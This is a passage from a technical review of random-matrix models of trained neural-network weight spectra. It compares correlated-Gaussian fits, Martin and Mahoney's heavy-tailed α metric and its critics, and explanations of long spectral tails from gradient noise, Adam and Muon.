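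This implies that five of the 13 parameters should be zero: the mean that compares the diagonal with the rest, and all four covariances. Four of the seven variances should also be equal, because they describe what is left after removing row and column sums, and separate reordering mixes all of it. In the published fits for all six trained matrices, the five parameters are zero to within about three standard errors, and the four variances are nearly equal: 0.14 each in the first matrix with the Gaussian start, 0.19 to 0.20 in the second, and 0.26 to 0.28 in the third. Eight of the 13 parameters, the five near zero and three of the four matching variances, therefore add almost no information about these networks.

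The third matrix also fits the pattern, although its outputs are ten specific digits, which cannot be relabelled. The hidden neurons on its other side have no fixed order, so averages over many runs come out as if the outputs had none either. The fit leaves out any differences between the digits.

The four variances that remain, for the Gaussian start, are:

| Pattern in the matrix | Independent numbers | Before training | First matrix | Second matrix | Third matrix |
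|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all entries | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Differences between column sums | 9 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Differences between row sums | 9 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Everything else | 81 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

If the entries were independent with equal variance, all the numbers in a column would be the same. They differ, so training made the weights depend on one another, but the correlations between individual weights are small. In the first matrix, two weights in the same row or column have a correlation of about −0.016. The strongest correlation in the third matrix is about −0.045, between weights in the same row. Under Aldous's formula, an infinite matrix cannot have negative correlations of this kind, so they must depend on the layers being small.

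The third matrix's value of 0.14 may be low because training roughly preserves the sum of each hidden neuron's ten outgoing weights. For every image, the error signals at the ten outputs add up to zero, so plain gradient descent would not change these sums. Adam would not preserve them exactly because it rescales each weight's step separately. This explanation requires the rows to correspond to hidden neurons, which the notation suggests but the paper does not state.

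### What a refitted simple Gaussian would explain

Hirst and Ramgoolam reject a Gaussian that keeps its mean and variance from before training. Their test therefore combines the claim that the mean and variance changed with the claim that the weights became correlated. They did not fit a new mean and variance to the trained weights, but their published parameters are enough to estimate how well such a model would fit.

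In the first matrix, the refitted Gaussian has a mean of 0.038 and a variance of 0.136, compared with 0 and 0.1 at the start. In the third, it has a mean of −0.063 and a variance of 0.265. The Wasserstein distance measures how much of the change the mean and variance capture.

| Squared Wasserstein distance to the 13-parameter fit | First matrix | Third matrix |
|---|---|---|
| From the initial Gaussian | 0.43 | 4.5 |
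| From the refitted simple Gaussian | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Share explained by the new mean and variance | about 96% | about 95% |

These figures are approximate because they come from rounded parameters, but nearly all of the movement that Hirst and Ramgoolam measured seems to be a change of scale and a small shift of the mean. In the third matrix, most of the remaining distance comes from the unusually stable row sums.

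A change of scale would also explain why the deviations are so similar from layer to layer. For networks with Gaussian initial weights, Hirst and Ramgoolam found correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 between the layers' lists of 13 deviations. With uniform initial weights, the correlations were about 0.99. If only the variance grows, the quadratic invariants shift in the same ratios, measured in standard errors, however large the growth is, so the layers' lists would be proportional.

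The refitted model is still not exactly right. In the first matrix, the variance of the overall sum is about 9 standard errors below its prediction, and in the third, the variance of the row sums is about 30 below. These errors are much smaller when measured in standard deviations between runs, the unit used to judge the 13-parameter model. In the first matrix, the refitted model would miss each of the 11 quadratic invariants by less than half a standard deviation. In the third, it would miss one by about a full standard deviation. The case for a correlated model is therefore modest for the third matrix and, unless very small effects matter, weak for the first.

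### What averages over runs leave out

Each trained matrix can have a lot of structure even when the average correlations between weights are small. Suppose training adds a learned direction c · uvᵀ to every starting matrix, and the entries of u and v have random signs that differ from run to run. Within each run, the changes to all the weights depend on the same u and v, and the addition can produce an outlier in the spectrum. Averaged over runs, the correlations between weights cancel, and only the extra variance remains. The 13-parameter fit would then describe the weights as independent draws with a larger variance. It would also fail to capture a learned covariance of the rainbow kind if the covariance points in a different direction in every run.

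Higher-order invariants could detect such structure. The most direct choice is ΣWᵢⱼWₖⱼWₖₗWᵢₗ, which equals the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values and rises sharply if a few of them are large. It has four separate indices, whereas the quartic invariants that Hirst and Ramgoolam tested have one, two, seven or eight. Their results therefore don't show whether the trained matrices have the singular values that a Gaussian model would predict.

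## The view that training replaces the random law with a heavy-tailed one

The models described so far all include a Gaussian matrix, even if training changes its covariance. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that such models fail for large, well-trained networks, whose spectra have power-law tails. They call their theory heavy-tailed self-regularisation because they think training itself limits the complexity of the weights, much as an explicit penalty would.

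They use the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, the squares of the singular values of W. For a square matrix with entry variance 1/n, the upper Marchenko–Pastur edge is therefore at 4, rather than at 2 as it is for the singular values.

### From a random-like spectrum to a power law

Martin and Mahoney write a trained weight matrix as a random part plus a learned part. They distinguish five main stages of training, and a sixth for training that goes wrong.

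| Stage | Spectrum | Learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur curve | Absent or small |
| Bleeding-out | Extra eigenvalues just above the edge | Medium |
| Bulk plus spikes | Random bulk and a few eigenvalues far above it | Large, with low rank |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs into a tail | Spread over many directions |
| Heavy-tailed | Power law, with no good Marchenko–Pastur fit | Much larger than the random part |
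| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues at zero | Over-regularised |

The first three stages match the account of a random bulk with a few learned outliers, and the disagreement is about the later stages. LeNet5, a digit classifier from 1998, ended with a bulk and spikes, whereas AlexNet and nearly every other large model that Martin and Mahoney examined had a power-law tail.

They also produced all the stages in one small network, a reduced AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. As they cut the batch size from 500 to 2, the network's fully connected layers went from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. An extreme weight penalty produced rank collapse. But assigning a layer to a stage takes some judgement. For one layer trained with a batch size of 16, they fitted the bulk twice, first after removing 9 eigenvalues as spikes and then after removing 18.

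### How to fit the exponent

The theory's main quantity is the exponent α in

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), for λ above some λ_min

where ρ is the density of eigenvalues. A smaller α means a longer tail. With α = 2, 10% of the tail eigenvalues are more than ten times λ_min. With α = 4, only 0.1% are.

Martin and Mahoney use a standard statistical procedure.

1. Choose a trial value of λ_min and keep the k eigenvalues at or above it.
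2. Calculate the maximum-likelihood estimate, α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).
3. Measure the largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance).
4. Repeat for other values of λ_min and keep the one with the smallest gap.

Suppose the tail consists of the eigenvalues 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6. Their logarithms add up to 4.17, so α = 1 + 6/4.17 = 2.44. If the tail starts at 2 instead, only three eigenvalues remain and α is 2.99. The usual standard error, (α − 1)/√k, is 0.59 for the first fit. Real layers have far more eigenvalues, so the random error is smaller, but the estimate still depends on where the tail begins. Multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number leaves α unchanged, so α describes the shape of the spectrum and not its size.

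*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports fits to nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 architectures. Between 70% and 80% of the matrices had an α between 2 and 4, and 10% to 20% had an α below 2.

Fitting an exponent does not prove that the data follow a power law. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) warns that other distributions, such as the lognormal, can also look straight on logarithmic axes, and that a power law with an exponential cut-off often fits better. Martin and Mahoney themselves found that the estimator works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5. Yet users of the method often accept higher values as healthy. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes using the exponent α to monitor a language model during training, gives 2 to 6 as the typical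 range for well-trained layers. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives 2 to 4 and associates anything higher with undertrained, nearly random layers.

The fit also excludes all eigenvalues below λ_min. Martin and Mahoney obtained exponents of 2.27, 2.19 and 2.07 for the three fully connected layers of VGG19, while Thamm and colleagues found that most of the network's singular vectors look random. These results can both be right because a spectrum can have a long tail even if the rest of it is largely random.

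### Heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed entries

The simplest way to get a power-law spectrum is to draw the matrix's entries from a power law. If their density falls as |x|^(−1−μ), a few huge entries dominate. An entry of size x produces an eigenvalue of about x², so the eigenvalue density falls as λ^(−α), with α = 1 + μ/2. Martin and Mahoney found that this relation holds well for μ below 2, and so for α below 2. Most trained layers have an α above 2, where the finite size of the matrix distorts the fitted exponent.

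Martin and Mahoney use random matrices with heavy-tailed entries only as a stand-in for strongly correlated weights. A tail caused by huge entries would survive shuffling, but when they shuffled the entries of a trained layer in their small network, the spectrum returned to the Marchenko–Pastur shape. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that SGD can in principle produce heavy-tailed weights. However, in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney conclude from earlier measurements that trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra but entries that are not heavy-tailed.

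They therefore propose a random-matrix law that has the first property without requiring heavy-tailed entries, the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution. It comes from a joint density for N eigenvalues,

q(λ₁, …, λ_N) ∝ Πᵢ e^(−V(λᵢ)) · Πᵢ<ⱼ |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N)

where the function V sets how likely each eigenvalue would be on its own. The second product is zero whenever two eigenvalues coincide, so it makes them repel each other. In an ordinary random matrix with real entries the power is 1, so κ equals N and grows without limit, which leads to the Marchenko–Pastur law. If κ stays finite as N grows, the repulsion is weak and the spectrum has no sharp upper edge. The smaller κ is, the longer the tail.

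Hodgkinson and colleagues connect κ to structure by estimating it for several kinds of matrix divided into n × n blocks of size m × m. With n = 100 and m = 10, κ is 1,000 for an unstructured symmetric matrix, about 10 for one built as a product of two smaller patterns, and 0 for a diagonal matrix. In a layer of a small AlexNet trained with different batch sizes, infinite κ (with spikes added where needed) described the more random spectra, while the longer-tailed ones needed values of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001.

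For weight matrices, the far tail of this law has the form

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(κ/2γ + κ/2 − 1) · e^(−βλ)

where γ is the ratio of the matrix's dimensions and β sets the scale of the cut-off. This is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because the exponential factor eventually wins. The power of λ is also always above −1, so an α between 2 and 4 cannot be the exponent of this law. It would have to be an average slope over the part of the curve where the exponential is already bending it downwards.

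The gaps between eigenvalues are harder to reconcile with this view. With κ = 5.5 and 500 eigenvalues, the repulsion power is 0.011 instead of 1, so neighbouring eigenvalues should be spaced almost as if they were independent. But in trained image classifiers, Thamm and colleagues found close to the full repulsion of an ordinary random matrix. The distribution may therefore fit the shape of trained spectra without describing how the eigenvalues interact.

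### Using α to judge a network

According to the theory, networks whose layers have a smaller α, down to about 2, should perform better on new data. Researchers would then be able to compare published models without test data. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) analysed hundreds of pretrained models for this purpose in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*. They found that matrix norms track reported accuracy among well-trained models but often fail to distinguish well-trained models from poorly trained ones.

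The measure that did best in that analysis was AlphaHat, which combines shape with size:

α̂ = Σ α · ln λ_max

The sum is over the layers, and λ_max is a layer's largest eigenvalue. So a good result for AlphaHat is not necessarily a good result for α.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, tested α and measures of size separately on about 150 image classifiers from a public competition. Among networks of the same depth, α fell as accuracy rose, as the theory predicts. But when they pooled different depths in one of the two tasks, α rose with accuracy. The average log of the largest eigenvalue also reversed direction in that task. These reversals are examples of Simpson's paradox, caused here by depth, which affects both accuracy and the spectrum. Martin and Mahoney conclude that α is useful for comparing training settings within one architecture, while size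 measures pick up differences between architectures. This is a reasonable defence of α, but it means giving up on ranking unrelated models by α alone.

### What SETOL derives and what it assumes

In SETOL, Martin and Hinrichs try to derive α and AlphaHat from the statistical physics of learning. They start with a model in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, and extend it from weight vectors to weight matrices. They then write a layer's quality as an integral over random matrices and evaluate it for very large layers. The theory identifies α = 2 with ideal learning and treats it as a boundary between generalisation and overfitting. It also adds a second test for an ideal layer, the ERG condition. The name comes from the exact renormalisation group, a method physicists use to replace small-scale detail with its large-scale effects.

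Several steps in SETOL are assumptions. Martin and Hinrichs list the ERG condition as one of two simplifying assumptions, although they also give an approximate derivation of it. To evaluate the integral, they need a formula for the R-transform, a function of the spectrum, and they choose one from a set of heuristic models, one of which leads to AlphaHat. Most importantly, the user measures the spectrum in a trained network and puts it into the formulas, so SETOL does not show that training by gradient descent must produce a power law.

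Martin and Hinrichs tested their assumptions on a three-layer network and found good agreement. They also found that α and the ERG condition agree closely in large pretrained models. This supports the link between the two measures, but both come from the same spectrum, so their agreement is not independent evidence that either predicts accuracy.

### A free energy from the final layer

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), again including Mahoney, took a Bayesian approach instead in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. They split a network into its final weight matrix W, which has m outputs, and the features Φ that feed into it.

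1. Draw random final weights from a Gaussian and ask how probable they make the training labels Y, given the features. The negative logarithm of this probability is the Bayes free energy. A lower value means that the features suit the labels better.
2. Assume that the trained network fits every training label exactly, with the smallest final weights that can do so. W is then determined by Φ and Y.
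3. Use this relation to replace Φ with W. The remaining terms depend only on the data, so they cancel when comparing models trained on the same data.

The result needs only the eigenvalues of WᵀW:

F = (ω/2) · mean(λ) − ½ · mean(ln λ) + ½ · ln(2π/ω)

Here ω is one over the assumed variance of the final weights, up to a factor of m. F is smallest when ω = 1/mean(λ), and it then equals a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. The logarithmic term is zero when the eigenvalues are all equal. For eigenvalues of 1, 4 and 16, the means are 7 and 4, and the term is 0.28.

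So a more uneven spectrum gets a worse score, which seems to contradict the paper's title. Wilson and colleagues prove that within the high-temperature family, F approaches its lowest value as the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. They respond that random weights generally cannot fit a complex training set, so the formula should be used only to compare networks that fit their data.

The derivation also assumes a squared-error loss, whereas classifiers and language models normally use a different one. Large language models often do not fit their training data exactly either, as Wilson and colleagues note. The formula nevertheless correlated with accuracy in three collections of models:

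- −0.71 for image classifiers from the torchvision library, leaving out vision transformers and models that randomly switch off inputs to the final layer during training (dropout);
- −0.66 for six Pythia language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters;
- −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 language models, with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters.

With only six models, rank correlations at least this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about 18% of the time for Pythia and 10% for Qwen3.5. Size is also a likely confounder, because larger models in a family tend to be both wider and more accurate, and the version of the formula used for language models was not derived for comparing networks of different widths.

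### Optimal heaviness

Wilson and colleagues then asked how the tail affects F. They define heaviness as h = κ/β and prove that, for a spectrum that reaches down to zero, F has a single minimum at h* = 2γ/ω. In this family, however, the mean eigenvalue is h/2γ. At a fixed matrix shape, h therefore measures the average squared size of the weights, and the optimum is just the point where the mean eigenvalue equals 1/ω.

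They trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs and set ω to one over the mean eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error. This choice makes h equal h* at that epoch, so it guaranteed their finding that test error was lowest when h equalled h*. It does not guarantee their other finding, that the free energy followed test error over the rest of training, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. When they recalculated ω at every epoch, the correlation became very poor. They acknowledge that having to tune ω afterwards is a limitation, since the method cannot yet be used to decide when to stop training.

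In the Pythia models, by contrast, h stayed close to the optimum while κ rose and test error fell. If κ rises at a nearly constant h, β must rise too, and the fitted law moves towards Marchenko–Pastur. By this measure, the spectra became less heavy-tailed as the models improved, the opposite of the progression Martin and Mahoney described.

### Comparisons across model families

The same paper contains some of the strongest evidence against α as a general measure of quality. Wilson and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each of several measures and ImageNet accuracy. If the measures worked as intended, every correlation in this table would be clearly negative.

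| Models, pooled across families | Sum of squared weights | AlphaHat | α | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older ResNet, VGG and DenseNet weights | −0.88 | −0.87 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Current models without dropout | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.71 |
| Current models with dropout | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

AlphaHat does well on the older weights, the ones used in the original analysis, but the plain sum of squared weights does just as well. The two columns stay close in the other rows too, even where both have the wrong sign. This suggests that AlphaHat's success came mainly from the size of the weights. Wilson and colleagues suggest that newer training recipes may have over-regularised the weights and that new measures are needed. Their own free energy works in only one of the four rows.

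Correlations within a single family look stronger, often reaching −1.00, but each family contains very few models. Torchvision has two Wide ResNets, for example, and a rank correlation between two models can only be 1 or −1.

### Independent tests

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested whether the measures stay the same when a network's behaviour does. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by b and dividing the next by b leaves every output and each layer's α unchanged, but can change each layer's norms and its contribution to AlphaHat by any amount. They say that averaging over layers does not help, but the average log norm stays the same because the changes in the two layers cancel exactly. AlphaHat does change, unless both layers have the same α.

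To test α itself, they trained 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 neurons on handwritten digits. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, and the mean α of every layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, as the theory predicts. They then replaced the weights of one layer at a time with either that layer's starting weights or a new random draw. Many networks stayed accurate even though the replaced layer's α moved far outside the range from 2 to 6, while others lost most of their accuracy even though α stayed near 5.

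A defender of the theory could accept the first result, because a layer reset to its starting weights is untrained and a high α correctly identifies it as such, even if the network works without that layer's training. The second result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a random layer that ruins the network gets a good score. Mason-Williams and colleagues also sampled 10,000 untrained layers and found that a small share had an α between 2 and 6. They report similar failures for larger models, including ResNet34, GPT-2 and Pythia-1B.

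They also controlled α directly by fixing the singular values of every layer at the start and training only the singular vectors, with α set between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20. They conclude that networks can generalise well whatever their average α. A power-law spectrum is then not required for good performance, though it may still be a common by-product of ordinary training.

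Weights can still be used to predict accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used 120,000 small convolutional networks to train predictors whose only input was a network's weights. Even when given only simple statistics of the weights, the predictors ranked networks with an R² above 0.98, and they could also rank networks trained on a dataset they had not encountered. These predictors learn which statistics matter from many networks of known accuracy, whereas α is supposed to work for a single network without such examples.

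## What produces the long tail, and whether correlated Gaussian weights explain it

Researchers disagree about the cause and shape of the long upper tail in the singular values of trained weight matrices. Random errors in the gradient may spread the values out, or the learned signal may. The tail may follow a power law, or it may come from Gaussian weights with a learned covariance, which can produce a very similar spectrum.

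### How gradient noise pushes singular values apart

In 1962 the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out how the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix move when its entries receive small random changes, like those from SGD's random batches. The eigenvalues wander randomly and repel one another, a process called Dyson Brownian motion.

A 2 × 2 matrix shows why. If it has a and b on the diagonal and c in the other two corners, its eigenvalues differ by √((a − b)² + 4c²). A random c widens this gap whether it is positive or negative. When c is small compared with |a − b|, it moves each eigenvalue away from the other by about c²/|a − b|, so the repulsion is stronger when a and b are closer together.

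Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, applied this to WᵀW, whose eigenvalues xᵢ are the squared singular values of W. With learning rate η and batch size B, one training step gives

xᵢ → xᵢ + ηKᵢ + (η²/B) · Σⱼ gᵢ²/(xᵢ − xⱼ) + (η/√B) · √2 gᵢξᵢ

where the sum runs over the other eigenvalues, Kᵢ is the average pull of the gradient, gᵢ measures the gradient noise and ξᵢ is a standard Gaussian random number. Suppose that training continues until the distribution of eigenvalues stops changing, and that the pull on each eigenvalue depends only on its own value. The distribution is then

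P ∝ Πᵢ<ⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| · exp(−(B/η) · Σᵢ Vᵢ(xᵢ)/gᵢ²)

where Vᵢ is lowest at the value that the loss favours. The learning rate and batch size appear only as the ratio η/B, so doubling both changes nothing. Practitioners had already found this "linear scaling rule" by experiment.

Aarts and colleagues tested the theory on networks with ten visible and ten hidden neurons, using restricted Boltzmann machines, which are simple networks that learn a probability distribution. Eight of the ten target eigenvalues formed four equal pairs, but noise split the pairs in the trained machines. Across 7,500 machines per setting, the gaps between paired eigenvalues followed the Wigner surmise. The average gap grew as √(η/B), so quadrupling the batch size halved it.

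The gaps that Thamm and colleagues measured in trained image classifiers are consistent with repulsion. But a random matrix has the same gaps before training, so these measurements do not show that gradient noise affected the weights.

Repulsion alone does not create a long tail either. If training only added independent Gaussian noise of equal variance to every weight, the weights would still be independent Gaussians, with a larger variance. Their spectrum would be a wider Marchenko–Pastur curve with an equally sharp edge.

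In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (2024), Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues trained a GPT-style model of 210,000 parameters with AdamW and tracked its query, key and value matrices, which help determine what information each token takes from the others. The variance of the fitted bulk rose from 1/3 to closer to 1, and 15–25% of the spectrum moved into a tail. Each matrix has only 16 singular values, so the tail contains about two to four. The researchers suggest that Brownian motion may have widened the bulk, but they cannot yet explain the tail.

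The gaps in the first layer's key matrix still followed the Wigner surmise. This counts against the high-temperature law of Hodgkinson and colleagues, as do the gaps in image classifiers.

### Theories in which noise produces the tail

Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, tried to derive the tail from a stochastic differential equation, which describes training as continuous motion with random kicks. They assume that the noise is equally strong in every direction. They also replace the loss with a simple force that pulls every squared singular value towards one common value. After dropping the highest-order terms, they get this density for the singular values σ of an m × n matrix:

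p(σ) ∝ σ^((m−n+1)/2) · e^(−cσ²)

where c is larger when the pull is strong and the noise is weak. Olsen and colleagues describe this as a density with power-law tails, but the exponential factor soon dominates. For a square matrix, going from ten to twenty times the mean squared singular value reduces the density of squared singular values by a factor of about 2,000. A power law with exponent α = 3 would reduce it by a factor of 8. The formula therefore does not explain a true power law.

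It also fits the measured tails only roughly. When Olsen and colleagues fit it to the singular values beyond the random edge, it matched the general shape but predicted far too few values. In another test, they forecast a layer's eight largest singular values over 800 batches, and the forecast worked well until about batch 300, when the tail began to form. The forecast also used gradient information, so its early success does not show that noise was driving the changes. They attribute the errors to real SGD noise being stronger in some directions than in others, and they interpret the values beyond the edge as learned features.

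An older group of theories gets power laws from noise that multiplies the weights. Take a single weight w that predicts y from x. For a squared-error loss, an SGD step is

w → (1 − ηx²) · w + ηxy

The factor in brackets changes with each example. Suppose its absolute value is 2 in a fifth of the steps and 1/2 in the rest. The weight usually shrinks, but an occasional run of doublings makes it very large. In the long run, the probability that its size exceeds a large value z falls only about as fast as 1/z². A larger learning rate makes factors above 1 more common, and so does a smaller batch, because it averages over fewer examples.

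*The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) proves that heavy tails of this kind are not specific to deep learning. It also treats the heavy-tailed spectra that Martin and Mahoney found as a sign that the weights themselves are heavy-tailed, but *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* notes that strong correlations between weights could also produce such spectra, and leaves a proof for spectra to future work. Xie, Tang and colleagues point out in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* that researchers also disagree about whether the gradient noise itself is heavy-tailed.

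### Long tails without gradient noise

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained the same network, with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden neurons, in several ways on 2,000 synthetic examples. They did not find the pattern expected if noise caused the tail, in which SGD produces one and training without batches does not.

| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Spectrum after training |
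|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all examples | 5 | 0.364 | Unchanged bulk |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged bulk |
| SGD | 22 | 0.238 | Bulk and one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Long tail |

SGD with a small learning rate left the spectrum unchanged, even though it is noisy. A learning rate 220 times larger produced an outlier but no long tail. The network with the long tail had the lowest error in this comparison, but Wang and colleagues conclude from their wider experiments that a heavy tail does not in itself cause good performance.

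In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the noise by using all the examples at every step. They trained a network of the same dimensions to copy a teacher that responds to one direction of the input. Plain gradient descent needed a learning rate of about 2,000 to create an outlier in one step, whereas Adam needed about 0.1.

The difference comes from Adam's first step, which moves every weight by nearly the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. The early gradient is close to rank one. Keeping only the signs of a rank-one matrix's entries gives another rank-one matrix, so almost the whole step goes into a single direction. If every weight moves by exactly η, the signal strength is η · √(1,500 × 1,000), or about 1,225η. The BBP threshold for this starting matrix, whose entries have variance 1, is about 35, so an outlier should appear once η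 exceeds about 0.03. In the experiments, an outlier appeared at η = 0.1 but not at 0.01.

With more steps, the outlier developed into a tail. At a learning rate of 0.2, the outlier appeared after the first step, the bulk had begun to spread by step 5, and a long tail was forming by step 50. The process took up to 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and about a million at 0.01. Kothapalli and colleagues also found long tails in two standard image classifiers after only ten full-batch Adam steps. In their experiments, tails could appear long before the training loss was low, so a long tail does not show that a network is well trained.

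Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, measured how long the change takes in 330 noise-free runs. For runs that developed a tail, the number of steps was roughly

t ≈ C · Δ^(−0.63) · d^0.77

where C is a constant, Δ is the distance between the outlier and the bulk after the first step, and d is the number of inputs. Doubling Δ cuts the time by about a third, and doubling the number of inputs (with the width and number of examples in proportion) increases it by about 70%. The formula explains about 68% of the variation between these runs.

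Adam and AdamW produced tails by Liu's criterion, but plain gradient descent and a method that uses only the gradient's sign did not, even when they created outliers. Since Adam's first step is almost a pure sign step, its running averages probably help spread the signal over more directions. They cannot do this alone, because Liu proved that Adam's updates can stay rank-one if every gradient is a multiple of the same rank-one matrix.

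Kothapalli and colleagues, by contrast, reported a heavy tail after ten steps of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 2,000. Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of a tail. Liu required an α between 1.4 and 3, a spectrum not dominated by one outlier, and a rising effective rank (a measure of how many directions carry the matrix's size). Liu required only a loose fit to a power law, allowing a Kolmogorov–Smirnov score of up to 0.35. With a score that high, fewer than 20 independent values would normally be enough to reject a power law.

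A single outlier can also distort α. If a tail has 50 eigenvalues and an estimated α of 4, adding one eigenvalue 1,000 times as large as the tail's lower limit reduces the estimate to about 3.2. Kothapalli and colleagues found this kind of distortion at learning rates between 1 and 100.

Recent theory also gives the learned signal a larger role. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the teacher's accumulated influence on SGD adds outliers to a Marchenko–Pastur bulk. Park and colleagues, who include all three physicists who proposed the first Dyson account, also attribute useful outliers to the signal. They argue that a power law eventually develops when the learning rate is too high for steady training, and that any outliers in that regime are not aligned with the signal.

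Gradient noise is therefore not necessary for a long tail, at least in these small networks, though it may still contribute in ordinary training. Martin and Mahoney found heavier tails when they reduced the batch size, as a noise theory would predict. But smaller batches also mean more steps per epoch, which gives the learned signal more time to spread.

### What Muon does to the spectrum

Muon gives another way to test whether the tail comes from the data or from the optimiser. With weight decay of strength s and learning rate η, a step turns W into (1 − ηs)W − ηO, where O is the update and its singular values are all about 1. If the largest singular value of W is above 1/s, the decay removes more from it than the update can add. The spectrum therefore cannot stay above 1/s, which is 10 for s = 0.1, and any power-law tail must end there.

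*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) found that Muon restrained the singular values of the query, key and value matrices in a LLaMA model with 0.5 billion parameters, but AdamW did not. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) found that after the early phase of training, singular values shifted about a tenth as much under Muon as under Adam.

*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) measured the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. It is about n/4 for a random n × n matrix and falls towards 1 when a single direction dominates. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the stable rank collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon, and Muon gave a lower validation loss. In a small vision transformer, the stable rank did not collapse under either optimiser, and AdamW did better. The optimiser's effect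 on the spectrum therefore depends on the data, and a flatter spectrum is not always better.

Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, separated two parts of Muon's effect by changing only the update's singular values above or below a threshold. Shrinking the largest ones kept the weight spectrum flat but did not account for the lower loss. On language models, Muon's advantage came from amplifying directions that were otherwise too weak to train. An optimiser can therefore change the shape of the spectrum and improve performance without the first causing the second.

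*Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (2025) reports that Muon matched AdamW on a 16-billion-parameter language model with about 52% of the computation, so the choice of optimizer matters for current models. Long tails in older models may partly reflect the use of Adam.

### The whitening test

The dispute over the tail's shape can be framed as whether the rainbow model is right that a trained matrix is just a Gaussian random matrix with a learned covariance. If it is, whitening the matrix with that covariance should restore the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. The covariance must not be estimated from the same matrix alone, because whitening would then make every singular value equal, whatever the weights were.

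Guth and colleagues avoided this by training 50 scattering networks with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, rotating their covariances into common coordinates and averaging them. They then used the average to whiten every network's weights. In the sixth layer, whitening reduced the share of eigenvalues outside the Marchenko–Pastur range from more than 25% to 8%. After whitening, the share was 4% in the fourth layer and 2% in the second. The first layer fitted less well.

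The covariance therefore explains most, but not all, of the departure from a random spectrum. In a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, almost no eigenvalues would be outside the range. Some of the remaining 8% may come from errors in the estimated covariance, and some from structure that a covariance cannot describe. Guth and colleagues also projected the weights onto individual principal directions and got histograms close to bell curves, but they accept that a statistical test could still distinguish the trained weights from Gaussian ones.

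They take the result as evidence against Martin and Mahoney's power-law explanation. But Martin and Mahoney attribute the tail to correlations, and whitening would also remove much of a tail produced that way. The result mainly rules out independent heavy-tailed weights. In their newer theory, Hodgkinson and colleagues similarly trace power laws to correlations in the data, to lower "temperature" during training (less random variation around good solutions), and to eigenvectors that are less varied than those of a random matrix.

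Correlated Gaussian weights can have a power-law spectrum. If the eigenvalues of the covariance follow a power law, so do the large eigenvalues of the weight matrix, with the same exponent. The whitening test therefore shows how much of the tail a covariance can account for, but the shape of the tail depends on the covariance's eigenvalues.

### How an exponential can look like a power law

Guth and colleagues found that the learned eigenvalues decay exponentially with rank:

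λᵣ ≈ A · e^(−r/r₀)

where r is an eigenvalue's position in order of size and r₀ is the number of positions over which the eigenvalues fall by a factor of about 2.7. In their ImageNet networks, r₀ rose from about 10 in early layers to about 60 in late ones. Under a power law with exponent α, the eigenvalues would fall much more slowly, as r^(−1/(α−1)), which is 1/√r for α = 3.

Guth and colleagues plotted eigenvalues against rank, whereas Martin and Mahoney fitted the eigenvalue density. If eigenvalues decay exponentially with rank r, as λ = A exp(−r/r₀), their density is r₀/λ up to a cut-off at A. On logarithmic axes, this density is a straight line up to the cut-off, so it can easily look like a power law.

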